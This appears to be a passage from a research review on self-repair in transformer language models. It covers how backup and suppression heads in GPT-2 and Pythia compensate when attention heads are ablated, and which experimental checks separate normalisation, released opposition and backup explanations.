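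The same question arises in the best-studied example of self-repair. GPT-2 small is given text saying that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and the correct answer is "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the names, originally 2.57 points, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over.

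Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on two of the copying heads and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the dose law, all of them counterweights. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, was for a head already known to suppress the name the model is about to predict. Five of the others were documented backup heads, with slopes from −0.02 to −0.13. Ahmad and colleagues interpret the apparent backup as the release of opposition that was already active. The slopes fit that interpretation, but they would also fit heads that contributed nothing in the intact model.

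Gong and colleagues present these heads as dormant backups. They ranked each head by how much more its removal mattered once the three copying heads were gone. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, the same ranking method did no better than chance. The response therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does.

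They also removed the copying heads while holding the backup heads' outputs at their values from the intact model, and the margin fell sharply. This shows that the backups' response causes the repair. It doesn't show whether the backups had no effect on the right name's score before the removal or were lowering it, because holding their outputs fixed would block the response in either case.

Rushing and Nanda offer some evidence that these backup heads can take over copying the name. When they gave the backups the stream that the copying heads normally read, the backups began copying the name. They suggest that several heads can do the same task, and that the first to do it also writes a signal that it is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the task. This would make self-repair a by-product of iterative inference. They note that some heads, such as those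 that continue a repeated pattern, don't seem to be repaired this way.

Both kinds of response may occur together. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair on the same task into parts:

fall in margin = direct contribution lost − opposition released − net rise in other components − change due to normalisation.

When the ten strongest copying heads in GPT-2 XL were set to zero, the rest of the model restored 0.97 points of the margin. Known suppressing heads supplied 0.32 points by subtracting less, other components supplied 0.51, and normalisation supplied about 0.14. The suppressing heads had subtracted only 0.41 points in the intact model, so they would have supplied less than half of the repair even if they had stopped subtracting completely. Some of the 0.51 could also come from components subtracting less, because it includes any component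 that opposed the right name without meeting the criteria for a suppressing head.

Larger models repaired less. Removing heads that had contributed 0.5 points in total left the margin slightly above its original value in Pythia-410M but lowered it by about 0.38 points in Pythia-12B. The smaller model also had much more suppression to release, at 1.1 points compared with 0.2.

In the four smaller Pythia models, the logit lens showed the correct name's lead rising above its final value and then falling. Late layers were therefore revising the prediction in the intact model, but by reducing a correct answer's lead. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues suggest that suppression develops during training to limit this overshoot. Suppression and overshoot tended to rise and fall together over training, although this doesn't show that one caused the other.

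### What the dose account explains

The dose account fits the late feed-forward sublayers in Chinchilla 7B and the units that stopped erasing in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, because both opposed the token in the intact model. It could also explain some of the variation between tokens, since replacing a head's output with its output on random text gives a different dose each time. But Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat those experiments, and they directly tested only the true-or-false and name tasks.

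It also fits Patrawala and colleagues' finding that the opposition between neighbouring layers grows roughly in proportion to what the earlier layer adds, since scaling that addition amounts to applying a graded dose to a whole layer.

The account does not cover a component that has no connection to the core in the intact model and activates only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues say their results do not rule out such a component. They also have not shown that the attention sublayer that grew in Chinchilla 7B was a counterweight. Deng's removal of the last layers is a different case, because no later layers remained to compensate.

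### Checks that separate the explanations

Several checks give different results depending on why the total effect is small.

| Check | If only normalisation restored the score | If existing opposition weakened | If a backup took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the final normalisation scale at its intact value | The self-repair disappears | It remains | It remains |
| Measure later components before and after, at the same scale | No change | Negative contributions move towards zero | Contributions near zero or above become more positive |
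| Hold later components at their intact outputs | The self-repair remains | It disappears | It disappears |
| Try several replacement values | Most repair where the stream shrinks most | Repair follows the dose | Repair depends on whether the replacement still carries the needed signal |
| Apply graded doses | Repair follows the stream's length | A gradual response from the intact value | A gradual response or a sudden one |

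No single check is enough. Holding the normalisation fixed doesn't distinguish opposition from backup, and neither do graded doses if the backup responds gradually. Measuring the later components in the intact run does distinguish them. But holding components at their intact outputs combines states from two different runs, so the model may receive an input it would never produce by itself.

The effect of the final normalisation can be hard to separate from other effects. Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the normalisation layers from every GPT-2 model with only a small loss of quality. In the resulting models, a component's contribution to the scores is exactly its direct effect. Repeating the self-repair experiments on these models would rule out rescaling as an explanation, though self-repair may work differently in them than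 in the originals.

Another useful control replaces the block's change with one of the same size but the wrong content. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses such replacements in an image model that combines attention with another kind of layer. The replacements keep the length and position of the original change but remove its relation to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the content, not just the size of the disturbance.

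Self-repair can also occur when the damaged component still partly works, so it doesn't require setting outputs to zero. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to four bits, using a deliberately poor method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 points, but the margin fell by only 0.54. This result alone doesn't show how much of the repair came from normalisation.

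These checks matter for deleting whole layers, because a deletion sets everything the layer adds to zero. A better test would reduce the layer's addition in steps, replace it with its average in a separate run, and record how each later layer's contribution changes. Researchers should also plot the results for each prompt, since averaging across prompts could hide a layer that responds gradually on some and abruptly on others.
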